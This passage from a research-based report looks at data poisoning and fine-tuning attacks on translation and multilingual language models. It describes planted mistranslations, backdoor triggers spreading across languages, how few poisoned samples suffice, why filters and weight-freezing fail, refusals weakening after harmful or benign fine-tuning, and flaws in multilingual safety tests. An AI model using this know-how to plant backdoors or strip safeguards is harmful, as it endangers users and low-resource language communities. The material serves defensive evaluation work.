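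If this is right, the error should not spread from a language whose written words look unlike those of the other languages. Tamil is the only one of the six that does not use the Latin alphabet, so the team repeated the experiment with altered Tamil–Javanese examples. The planted errors appeared in nearly 90% of translations from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% of those from Tamil into English or Indonesian. The rate from English into Indonesian was zero. The tokens that trigger the error consist of Tamil characters, which do not appear in English sentences.

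The first experiment tested translation out of Indonesian and the second tested translation out of English, so they are not an exact match, but their results still fit the explanation well. Translation into Javanese from other languages showed a small effect, presumably because the model had also linked the planted words with Javanese output.

Tamil's separate script protected speakers of other languages, but not the people who use it. The 62% from Tamil into English is about twice the average from Malay into English, which was 32% even with 4,096 altered examples. This is probably because names in Tamil script were rare in the data, so the model had few correct translations to counter the wrong one. Odia, which also has its own script, is probably in the same position. Amharic shares its script with Tigrinya, so an error planted in one might spread to the other, but nobody has tested this.

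### Why low-resource data is the weak point

An attacker could corrupt Indonesian–English translation by altering Indonesian–English data, but many people can read both languages, and correct examples of most words are plentiful. Far fewer people can read both Malay and Javanese, and a developer in California or Beijing may not employ any of them.

Software often fails to detect planted mistranslations. Several published defences use a language model to pick out odd sentences, but Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that good models rarely exist for low-resource languages. Standard filters let through at least half of the altered examples in every test, and more than 90% in most.

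Planted mistranslations are harder to find because training data for low-resource languages is often full of ordinary errors. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read samples from 205 single-language or paired-language datasets in five large public collections, usually 100 lines from each. In 15 of the datasets, the sample contained no correct sentences, and in 87 less than half of the sample was usable. In CCAligned, a collection of parallel web text, only 5% of the sampled Javanese–English pairs were correct. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in another collection was Twi, a language of Ghana.

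These problems had gone largely unreported because developers look at totals. About 54% of sentences in the audited part of CCAligned were correct, but the average fell to 29% when every language was weighted equally, so that Javanese counted as much as German. The audit is five years old and does not cover newer collections such as FineWeb2, so its figures may not hold for today's data. Still, it helps explain how an altered example can go unnoticed in a public dataset for years.

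Accidental errors can look just like planted ones. The volunteers found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Software had matched them because they had the same form. If a reviewer finds one politician's name translated as another's in such a collection, they have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

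Automatic cleaning did not fix the data for the smallest languages. One widely used language identification program reached an average precision of only 40.6% on the CCAligned samples. A stronger one raised the share of Lingala text that was actually Lingala from 8% to 80%, but it also threw out half of the good sentences. That left about 3,000 of 22,000 sentences, probably too few to train on. Even perfect language identification would not catch an insult written in correct Lingala.

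Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reading 100 sentences before using any dataset, and they found that people who don't know the language can often recognize rubbish. For planted errors that sample is too small. If 1,024 of 430,000 pairs are altered, a random 100 has about a 21% chance of including even one:

1 − (1 − 1,024/430,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21

A reader would have to check about 1,260 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. This would take a few days for one person who knew both languages well enough to spot the errors. The planted words in this experiment were English words in Javanese text, so a Javanese reader would have noticed many of them. The same number of altered pairs among 54 million would be practically impossible to find by reading. Small datasets are easier to check, provided that someone who can read them has the time and is asked to do it.

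### Do planted behaviours cross languages in general models?

The Malay–Javanese result concerns a model built only for translation. For general language models, which many developers now adapt to translation, the evidence conflicts.

In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned general models on questions and answers in 12 languages, after altering a fifth of the examples in one or two of those languages. Each altered question ended with a certain sentence, and its answer was abusive, refused to help or promoted a brand. When the Portuguese and Vietnamese data was altered, a seven-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model BLOOM gave the abusive answer 71% of the time on average across the 12 languages, and more than 98% of the time in several. OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned through the company's service on altered French or Chinese data, gave the planted refusals in over 99%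 of cases on average.

In May 2026 a simplified repeat of the experiment gave the opposite result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three open-weight models with one to four billion weights on 6,000 examples, 2,000 each in English, Chinese and French. They planted a mention of McDonald's in 200 of either the English or the Chinese examples. The planted phrase did not spread to the other two languages in any of the 24 combinations of model, method and language they tested.

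Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look. On one of the models, the phrase appeared in only about 1% of answers in English, the language the team had altered, so it had little chance of spreading to other languages. Planting worked much better in Chinese, so the failure to spread from Chinese is stronger evidence. The goal was also hard, since even He and colleagues had trouble making a planted brand name spread when they altered only one language, though they altered a fifth of that language's examples, compared with a tenth in the repeat.

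Li and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' size, or more precisely from how well each model connects its languages. This fits the earlier results, in which larger versions of BLOOM were more susceptible than smaller ones, and GPT-4o more than GPT-3.5. In BLOOM, the behaviour also spread least to languages missing from its original training data, such as Thai and Korean.

But size cannot be the whole explanation. The translation model that carried errors from Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English had, judging by its published dimensions, only about 0.2 billion weights, far fewer than any model Li and colleagues tested. It had trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs that linked the languages word by word. Fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 separate questions and answers does not link languages in this way. The Malay–Javanese result is more relevant to translation, and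 the zeros from small chat models are not reassuring.

Small models can learn a planted behaviour. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English–French models whose original training data contains planted but harmless triggers, including sequences of text that make the models switch languages. The models were released so that others could practise detecting such triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses versions with 1 to 24 billion weights because their triggers work reliably. Small general models may instead lack the connection that carries a behaviour from one language to another.

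The dispute matters for languages with their own scripts. In experiments by He and colleagues, the triggering sentence was translated into each test language and still worked across writing systems. BLOOM and GPT-4o had evidently learned to react to the sentence's meaning, whereas the six-language translation model seems to have reacted to the characters. If a developer adapts a strong general model to translation, an error planted in Tamil might therefore reach English–Indonesian, though no published experiment in this group has tested this.

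The two kinds of model may also differ in how easily they recover. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced BLOOM's abusive answers only from 62% to 54%, but almost eliminated "illegal immigrant" from the German–English models' output. One possible reason is that the clean German–English data contained correct translations of "immigrant", which contradicted the planted ones. Clean questions and answers that never include the triggering sentence would not contradict the planted abusive answers.

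### How many altered examples it takes

Poisoning a large language model can take about the same number of altered documents as poisoning a small one, even though they make up a smaller percentage of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), trained general language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. About 250 altered documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

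Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to carry out harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of altered examples used in training. For a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviours survive the full later training of a commercial model.

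The German–English results seem to contradict this, since 16 altered pairs were plenty among 197,000 but 512 did almost nothing among 29.6 million. The difference is probably that the small dataset had no correct translations of the chosen words left in it, while the large one had 6,356 to compete with the altered ones. However much clean text a developer adds, it will provide almost no competing examples for a trigger that hardly occurs in ordinary text, like those in the 2025 study. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect when they added correct examples a few at a time. With 16 correct examples of "immigrant" in the data, it took twice as many altered ones to reach 80%.

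Low-resource languages are especially vulnerable to planted mistranslations. "Immigrant" is translated correctly thousands of times in any large German–English collection, but the name of a district official or a local clinic may appear in a Ngambay dataset twice or not at all, so there would be few or no correct examples to counter a few altered sentences. A community that knows which names and terms matter most can respond by adding enough correct examples to outweigh any mistranslations a stranger might have planted.

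It is uncertain how far the multilingual result applies to such a language. Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that data for Malay–Javanese is not especially scarce and that they used this pair because data for scarcer pairs is hard to get. Their model covered far fewer languages than NLLB-200, and adding languages could either dilute a planted error or let it spread to more related languages. They also did not test general language models adapted to translation.

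The stand-in is most doubtful for the smallest datasets. Alastruey and colleagues had 11,000 examples for Ngambay. Altering 1,024 of them would affect 9% of the data, and a Ngambay speaker reading the data would probably find an altered example within the first page or two. An attacker would need to alter far fewer to avoid notice, and nobody has measured how few would still work.

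## How fine-tuning in one language changes refusals in others

Fine-tuning can weaken a general language model's refusals, even in languages that were not in the fine-tuning data. This is a broader change than a planted mistranslation, which alters a few words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Researchers at Meta and four universities weakened refusals in other languages by fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples in a single language. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, though less predictably. One model carried out four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after an Oxford-led team fine-tuned it on ordinary Portuguese text.

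### A hundred harmful examples

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of two open-weight models with safety training, Qwen-2 (seven billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). They trained each copy on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, all in one language. They then tested the copies with harmful requests in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog.

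Two automatic judges read every answer. One was Llama Guard 3, a guard model, and the other was Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger general model. Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both judges called it harmful. If J₁ and J₂ are the two verdicts on an answer, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, then over n test requests

harmful-answer rate = (1/n) Σ min(J₁, J₂)

This cautious rule prevents some false alarms but excludes any harm that either judge misses. If one judge flags 60 answers out of 100 and the other flags 50, the rate can be anything from 10% to 50%, depending on how many answers both flagged. Both judges come from the Llama family, so they may miss the same things, particularly in languages that Llama models process poorly.

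The table shows what happened to Qwen-2 after fine-tuning on the English examples. The last two columns give its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, translated into each language.

| Language of the test | Harmful-answer rate before | Harmful-answer rate after | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 64.5 | 60.9 |
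| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 54.2 | 51.1 |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 50.5 | 42.0 |

The effect on Llama 3.1 was even larger. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Fine-tuning on harmful examples in the other languages had the same kind of effect, so the examples do not need to be in English.

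Poppi and colleagues conclude that the models kept their general ability. That is true of Llama 3.1 in the languages with the most data, where scores moved by about a point, and of Qwen-2 in English and Chinese. It's less true of Qwen-2 in Bengali, where the score fell from 50.5 to 42.0. Guessing scores about 25 on a test with four options, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The Bengali score fell by almost the same amount when the harmful examples were in Italian or Chinese. The English score rose slightly, so a developer who tested the model's knowledge only in English would have missed the decline.

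### Shared weights and the failure of freezing

Poppi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on English examples affects answers in other languages, such as Bengali, because the languages largely share the weights that support refusal. For each of five languages, they identified the 20% of the model's weights that mattered most to the loss of refusals. In the copy of Qwen-2 fine-tuned on English, the English set shared 90% of its weights with the Italian set, 68% with the Bengali set and 62% with the Arabic set. Two sets picked at random would have shared 20%. The English refusal set shared 36% of its weights with the set that mattered most for ordinary English instructions.

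About 46% of the weights in each set appeared in all five, which is roughly 9% of the whole model (0.46 × 20%). Chance would produce almost no such overlap. If the sets were random, a weight in the English set would also appear in the other four with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16%. The evidence for sharing is therefore strong, at least for these languages. But the common weights do not explain everything. When the team changed only those weights in Qwen-2, the harmful-answer rate rose to between 20% and 32% in the five languages, compared with 40% to 51% after full fine-tuning.

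The amount of sharing also did not predict which language would be worst affected. After fine-tuning on Chinese examples, Qwen-2 gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that sentence structure may affect how safety training carries over between languages, or that the judges may be more sensitive in some languages than in others.

The team tried to protect the model's refusals by freezing the shared weights so that later fine-tuning could not change them, then repeated the harmful fine-tuning. The model still lost its refusals, through changes to other weights. These changes alone raised Qwen-2's harmful-answer rate to between 16% and 31%, about as much as the changes to the original shared weights had. Almost all of these other weights were common to every language compared.

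Freezing would also have been hard to enforce. A host could impose it on customers of a fine-tuning service, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can unfreeze the weights. The experiment shows that even a host with full control would gain little from freezing. Poppi and colleagues instead recommend filtering harmful examples out of the training data in every language, which requires a filter that works in all of them.

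Teaching a model a language does not have to weaken its refusals, which is encouraging for people who adapt models honestly. The team also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that the open-source community had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. Its harmful-answer rate was 2.9% in Turkish and no more than 7.4% in the five other languages tested, much like the original model's.

### Harmless examples in nine languages

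Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning does the same damage when nobody intends it. They generated 1,000 ordinary English instructions and answers and checked by hand that none involved a harmful subject. They then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, and fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

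Fine-tuning six models in nine languages, with three runs at each of two training lengths, produced 324 models (6 × 9 × 3 × 2). The six originals and 27 models from a check with gentler training bring the total to 357. Each model received 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

In early trials, language models often refused to translate the harmful requests, although translating them for a safety test harms nobody. Such refusals also affect translators. The team therefore used Google Translate, and native speakers checked all 440 requests in each language and rewrote the faulty ones. To translate the models' answers into English, the team used NLLB-200, which has no refusals. A single automatic judge then assessed whether each answer carried out the request.

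The clearest case was Gemma-3-4B, which carried out four times as many of the Portuguese requests after fine-tuning on Portuguese as the original model did. Fine-tuning on English barely changed its English answers, and fine-tuning on other languages generally made it carry out fewer English requests. Someone who tested it only in English would probably have thought it was as safe as before, or safer.

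The results for the smallest models show how much the effect varies. The table gives the harmful-answer rate before and after fine-tuning on Portuguese or Hindi.

| Model and language of fine-tuning | English requests, before | English requests, after | Same-language requests, before | Same-language requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
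| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on harmless text weakened its refusals about as much as a deliberate attack. After fine-tuning on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B gave more harmful answers in English and fewer in Hindi. Gentler training usually made the changes smaller but did not prevent them. Gemma-3-1B's rate of harmful answers in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%.

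The falls in Qwen3-0.6B's harmful-answer rate are probably not an improvement. After fine-tuning, the model also carried out fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. Much longer training often reduced the harmful-answer rate of all the models to zero, apparently because they could no longer write usable answers of any kind. The larger Qwen3-4B also tended to give fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning, but it showed less sign of a general breakdown, so some of the increases in refusal may be real.

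A rise in a model's harmful-answer rate can reflect better fluency rather than weaker refusals. Most models started with lower rates in other languages than in English, perhaps because they wrote those languages less well. Fine-tuning that makes a model more fluent in Portuguese also makes it better at carrying out any request in Portuguese, including harmful ones. Fluency cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3-1B, whose Portuguese rate ended up at twice its original rate in English, a language it already wrote well. Still, training a model to write Ngambay will also make it better able to give harmful answers in that language.

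Hawkins and colleagues compared changes in the harmful-answer rate with changes in scores on a short general-knowledge test and found no consistent link. In Gemma-3-1B, the two tended to rise together. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmful answers increased as knowledge scores fell, while in most of the other models harmful answers fell and knowledge scores rose or held steady. A good knowledge score after fine-tuning is therefore very weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

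The amount of digital text in a language mattered in only two of the six models. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, rises were larger for languages with more text when the team tested the models in the language used for fine-tuning. This does not mean that low-resource languages are safer, because the low scores for Irish, the lowest-resource language in the study, may reflect bad text as much as intact refusals. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, against 2% or less for the other languages. NLLB-200 also translated only 74% of Irish and Tagalog answers correctly, against over 90% for the rest.

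### Do the two experiments conflict?

In the harmless fine-tuning runs, Llama-3.2-1B's refusals weakened in English and strengthened in Hindi. This could not have happened if refusals depended only on weights that act the same way in both languages. Languages may still share some of the weights behind refusal, so damage done in one could appear in others, but an English test cannot be relied on to reveal damage in every language.

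A looser version fits both sets of results. Damage can spread between languages through shared weights, but how far it spreads and in which direction depends on the training data and the model. Poppi and colleagues trained on examples that all rewarded carrying out harmful requests, so every example pushed against refusal. Ordinary instructions don't teach the model anything about refusal. They may still change the weights that support it as a side effect, but nothing in the data makes those changes consistently weaken or strengthen refusal.

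A direct comparison supports this explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma model separately on harmful data and on school mathematics problems. Both weakened refusals substantially, but the harmful data weakened them more.

Some of the apparent disagreement about direction also comes from the models' different starting points. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2 gave no harmful answers in English or Chinese by the two-judge count, so its rate could only stay the same or rise. In the Oxford-led study, Qwen3-0.6B was already carrying out 83% of the English requests, so its rate had far more room to fall than to rise.

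Model size is probably a weaker explanation than the type of data. Poppi and colleagues tested models with seven and eight billion weights, while the 357 models had four billion or fewer. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen models with eight and 14 billion weights, using harmless English and Hindi data. As in the smaller models, Llama gave more harmful answers in English and Qwen gave fewer. By contrast, harmful data had raised the rate of harmful answers in an earlier Qwen model of similar size.

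Differences in measurement may explain some of the rest. The Oxford-led team checked whether an answer carried out the request, while Poppi and colleagues checked whether it was harmful. The two measures can give different results because a model may answer a dangerous question with general information and a warning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the same English answers from models fine-tuned on harmless data. As training went on, their smallest model gave a smaller share of harmful answers but carried out a larger share of requests.

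The choice of test requests could also reverse the result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, it looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Over all 1,840 requests, the rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.9% in the version that was best at mathematics. This small increase is hard to reconcile with the substantial damage in *RefusalGuard*, which used the same model and the same collection of mathematics problems. Because the results disagree this much, a single percentage from one test is weak evidence about any model.

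Judges can also misclassify nonsense as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard 3 flagged many of these letters as unsafe, and the model's measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49%. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the two judges in the experiment with 100 harmful examples. The rise from 0% to 51% there is very unlikely to result from the same error, because the second judge makes that error less likely and the models had learned from full written answers.

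None of these quirks is likely to explain a fourfold rise in Portuguese either, because 94% of the Portuguese answers the team checked had been translated accurately. Both main findings are probably right, namely that harmful data damages refusals in every language where a model has them, and that nobody can yet predict the effects of harmless data from the model or the language. Separating the causes properly would require fine-tuning the same models on both kinds of data and testing them with the same requests and judges.

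In many languages, a model may refuse few harmful requests even before fine-tuning. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, before any fine-tuning, carried out 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that languages share refusal to different degrees. Fine-tuning could raise the Tajik rate by at most eight points, so a small increase in a language like this is not evidence that the model is safe.

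### Checking more than English

Testing in English would have caught the deliberate attack on Qwen-2, which raised the model's harmful-answer rate in English from 0% to 51%, but it would probably have missed the effect of harmless training on Gemma-3-4B in Portuguese. In about two thirds of the comparisons that Hawkins and colleagues made, fine-tuning and testing in another language produced a larger relative rise than doing both in English. A developer therefore has to test every language that the model will serve, including those that were not in the fine-tuning data. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) give the same advice in *Lost in Refusal*, where harmless training weakened the refusals of a small model, Tiny Aya, in Korean with no detected rise in harmful answers in English.

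The test has to include the original model, because a 20% rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning could be a rise from 5% or a fall from 40%. Even a small test can catch serious damage. With about 100 requests in a language, chance would rarely produce a rise from 5% to 20%, but a rise from 5% to 8% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Adding a few dozen harmless requests would show whether harmful answers fell because the model got better at refusing harmful requests or because it stopped working.

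### Accident or intent

Suppose a volunteer group fine-tunes Gemma-3-1B on Portuguese and publishes the result, and a user finds that it carries out 60% of harmful requests. That is higher than any rate in the table for Qwen-2 after deliberately harmful training. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They still show that a high rate cannot prove sabotage, because a thousand clean training examples could have produced it.

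Such accidents also happen with low-resource languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used LoRA to teach a model a low-resource language and its refusals weakened, although the data contained nothing harmful. The Turkish version of Llama 3.1 shows that this does not always happen. A group that adapts a model to its own language can't know whether refusals have weakened until it tests the model.

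The pattern across languages may help reveal sabotage. The harmful examples raised Qwen-2's rate to between 40% and 51% in all five languages in the table, while harmless data had uneven effects. A similar loss of refusals in every language is therefore somewhat more suspicious than a loss in one or two. But nobody has tested this as a detection method, and Gemma-3-1B got much worse in both English and the language of its fine-tuning after training on harmless data alone.

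The training data is much better evidence than the model's refusals. Anyone who read the data would notice a hundred harmful requests with full answers, and a group that keeps its data can show that it contains none. Without the data, an honest group can't convincingly answer an accusation of sabotage, and a saboteur can claim that the change was an accident. Intact refusals don't rule out sabotage, since a model can refuse every harmful request and still translate a politician's name as an insult.

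### Which translation models can lose refusals

These findings are relevant to translation models that developers adapt from general language models with safety training. One such model is TranslateGemma, which is based on Gemma 3, the family in which harmless fine-tuning caused the sharpest rises. Neither team tested TranslateGemma, so its behaviour after further fine-tuning is an open question. The question is pressing because Google recommends the model as a starting point.

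Models built only for translation, such as NLLB-200, don't refuse requests, so fine-tuning can't weaken their refusals, and a harmful-answer rate is not a useful measure for them. A community that only needs translation could avoid this risk by choosing such a model, though it would still be exposed to planted mistranslations and added toxicity. Some general models also refuse few requests even before fine-tuning, because their developers released them before any safety training.

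Fine-tuning can cause problems by making a model refuse either less or more often. If the court's translation model loses its refusals, it may write a new threat for somebody who asks. If it refuses more often, it may decline to translate the threat that the witness received, as language models did when Hawkins and colleagues tried to translate their test requests. A harmful-answer rate would show the first problem but make the second look like an improvement, so a translation team also has to count how often the model refuses to translate.

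## Safety tests in languages a model only partly understands

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request will rarely carry it out. Many safety tests label each answer either harmful or safe, so they count a misunderstanding as a safe answer. That apparent safety may disappear as fine-tuning improves the model's grasp of the language.

### Mixed-language requests to Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya is an open-weight general model with 3.35 billion weights that covers more than 70 languages. Cohere Labs, Cohere's research arm, designed it for further fine-tuning and local use. It is small enough to run on a phone, according to Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), an overview of research projects by outside teams that the company mentored.

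In one of these projects, seven volunteers tested the model with harmful requests that mixed two languages. Many multilingual people write this way every day, as in "Yaar, what's the scene", an English question that opens with a Hindi word for "friend". Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes how the team built the requests from recent news in seven areas, including fraud, privacy abuse and hate speech. They used new material because a model may have seen older public tests during training. They generated the requests in English–Hindi and English–Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them.

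Many of the answers were neither refusals nor clearly harmful. The model replied in the wrong language, treated the request as a text to translate, or wrote something incoherent. The team gave its automatic judge a separate label for these answers: "confused". Before any fine-tuning, Tiny Aya refused 66% of the requests and gave confused answers to about 30%, which leaves about 4% harmful. A two-way test would count everything except that 4% as safe:

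safe score = refused + confused = 66% + 30% = 96%

The confused answers may be harmless in themselves, but they would not stay confused if the model learned to read mixed-language text better. If it then complied with a share q of those requests, its harmful-answer rate would be

4% + q × 30%

The result could be anything from 4% to 34%. If the model treated these requests like the ones it already understood, q would be 4/70 and the rate would rise only to 5.7%. That assumes its refusals would work equally well on the requests that had confused it, and the volunteers cannot predict whether they would.

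The team also fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. Harmful answers rose sharply after as few as 50 examples under one configuration but stayed much lower under another. The models fine-tuned in English gave confused answers about 44% to 45% of the time. Even if such a model never refused, its harmful-answer rate could not exceed about 56%, so confusion can also hide damage from fine-tuning.

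These are preliminary results from volunteers with little computing power. They don't report the number of test requests or the judge's error rate, so the 30% is a rough figure. They suspect that the model's refusals are unreliable for mixed-language text, but they tested this with only one request.

### Confused answers in other tests

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the same model, Tiny Aya, on 291 harmful requests, each written in a single language. Before fine-tuning, it refused 71% of them in English and 51% in Swahili. Their guard model flagged 7% of the English answers and 6% of the Swahili ones as harmful or borderline. A score that only separated flagged answers from all others would therefore make Tiny Aya look slightly safer in Swahili, even though its refusal rate was 20 percentage points lower. At least 22% of the English answers and 43% of the Swahili ones were neither refused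 nor flagged. Some of these were probably harmless advice rather than confused answers, particularly in English.

Researchers had separated harmful answers from irrelevant ones before. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sent GPT-4 the same harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (meaning that the model recognized the request and refused) and irrelevant, then calculated two rates:

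harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, so they cannot make a model look safe. In Hausa, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 32% and a following rate, the share of answers that were relevant, of 76%. Out of 100 requests, that means about 24 harmful answers, 52 refusals and 24 irrelevant answers. A test that sorted answers only into harmful and safe would have counted the irrelevant ones as safe and scored GPT-4 as 76% safe. Across the nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged 30% and the following rate 74%, compared with about 1% and nearly 100% in the high-resource languages.

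Software translated both the requests and the answers in that study, and GPT-4 labelled the results without a high-quality human check. A bad translation back into English could have made a sensible Hausa answer look irrelevant. The figures are also old, and GPT-4's successors have had more multilingual training.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, May 2026) found much more confusion in small open-weight models. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. An automatic judge sorted the answers into refused, complied and unclear. The last column below shows how the Somali results would look on a test with only two categories.

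| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Two-way safe score in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 88% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 96% |

Aya-23, an older Cohere model that does not officially support Somali, gets the same 96% as Tiny Aya although it refused only five requests. It complied with 17 of the English requests, so it would score as safer in Somali than in English on a two-way test.

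Dahir also sent each model 50 harmless Somali requests. Llama's answers were on topic 6% of the time and helpful 2% of the time, so its poor Somali probably caused most of its unclear answers. Gemma did best, with 62% on topic and 32% helpful. It also refused more of the harmful Somali requests than any other model, but it wrote all nine of the harmful answers that were coherent Somali passages. Results from four models are suggestive at most, but they fit the idea that when a model understands a language better, some of its confused answers become refusals and others become harmful answers.

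Dahir alone translated the requests, labelled the harmless test and checked the judge. Dahir and the judge agreed on all 74 answers checked, but the check was not blind, and most of the answers were easy to classify. The gaps in refusal are so large that a few wrong labels would not remove them.

Large commercial models seem to get confused much less often. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They tested 61 configurations, mostly the same models at different randomness settings. Grok was the only family that showed signs of confusion, and its rate was 2.2% in a check. The harmful-answer rate was highest in English in 22 configurations, including all 16 for Grok. A low-resource language therefore doesn't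 always weaken refusals, and confusion cannot explain every low harmful-answer rate. But models that a community can download and run on a laptop are more like Dahir's four than these commercial models.

Automated filters can miss confused answers. *Minionese* (2026), a test of three models in 18 languages, leaves incoherent answers out of its harmful-answer rate and reports that almost every answer was coherent. One of the three models was the same Llama model that gave 81 unclear answers in Somali. The two tests used different languages and requests, but they also defined coherence differently. The *Minionese* filter checks an answer's language, characters and length, and it accepts English answers to requests in other languages. In Dahir's test with harmless requests, 90% of Llama's answers were mainly in Somali, so a filter like this would probably pass most of them even though few were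 on topic.

### Requests that make sense to speakers

A faulty translation can change what a test measures. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests that its makers had described as natively translated. Native speakers reviewed 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions and found notable problems or worse in 106 of them (11%). In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", so a model could answer the request without helping anyone steal a car. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the unexpected differences between languages, so errors like this distort the results for particular requests more than the averages.

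A correctly translated request can still be unsuitable for a safety test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from eight countries and the European Union. They translated more than 6,000 requests from English into nine languages and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that one copyright request had become harmless, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright there. The Farsi requests were in formal language, although people often chat with a model informally.

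The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends that native speakers write test requests from scratch. This brief from an industry body covers weapons and cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to requests involving a threat against a witness or an insult to a local ethnic group. But separately written requests are harder to compare across languages because one set may be more difficult. A community could use a translated set for comparison with English and a second set, written by its own speakers, to test for local dangers.

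For a safety test to measure refusals, the model must also be able to do what the request asks. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones. The model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, so its failure to reproduce them was evidence of weak Yoruba rather than refusal.

### Human checks of automatic judges

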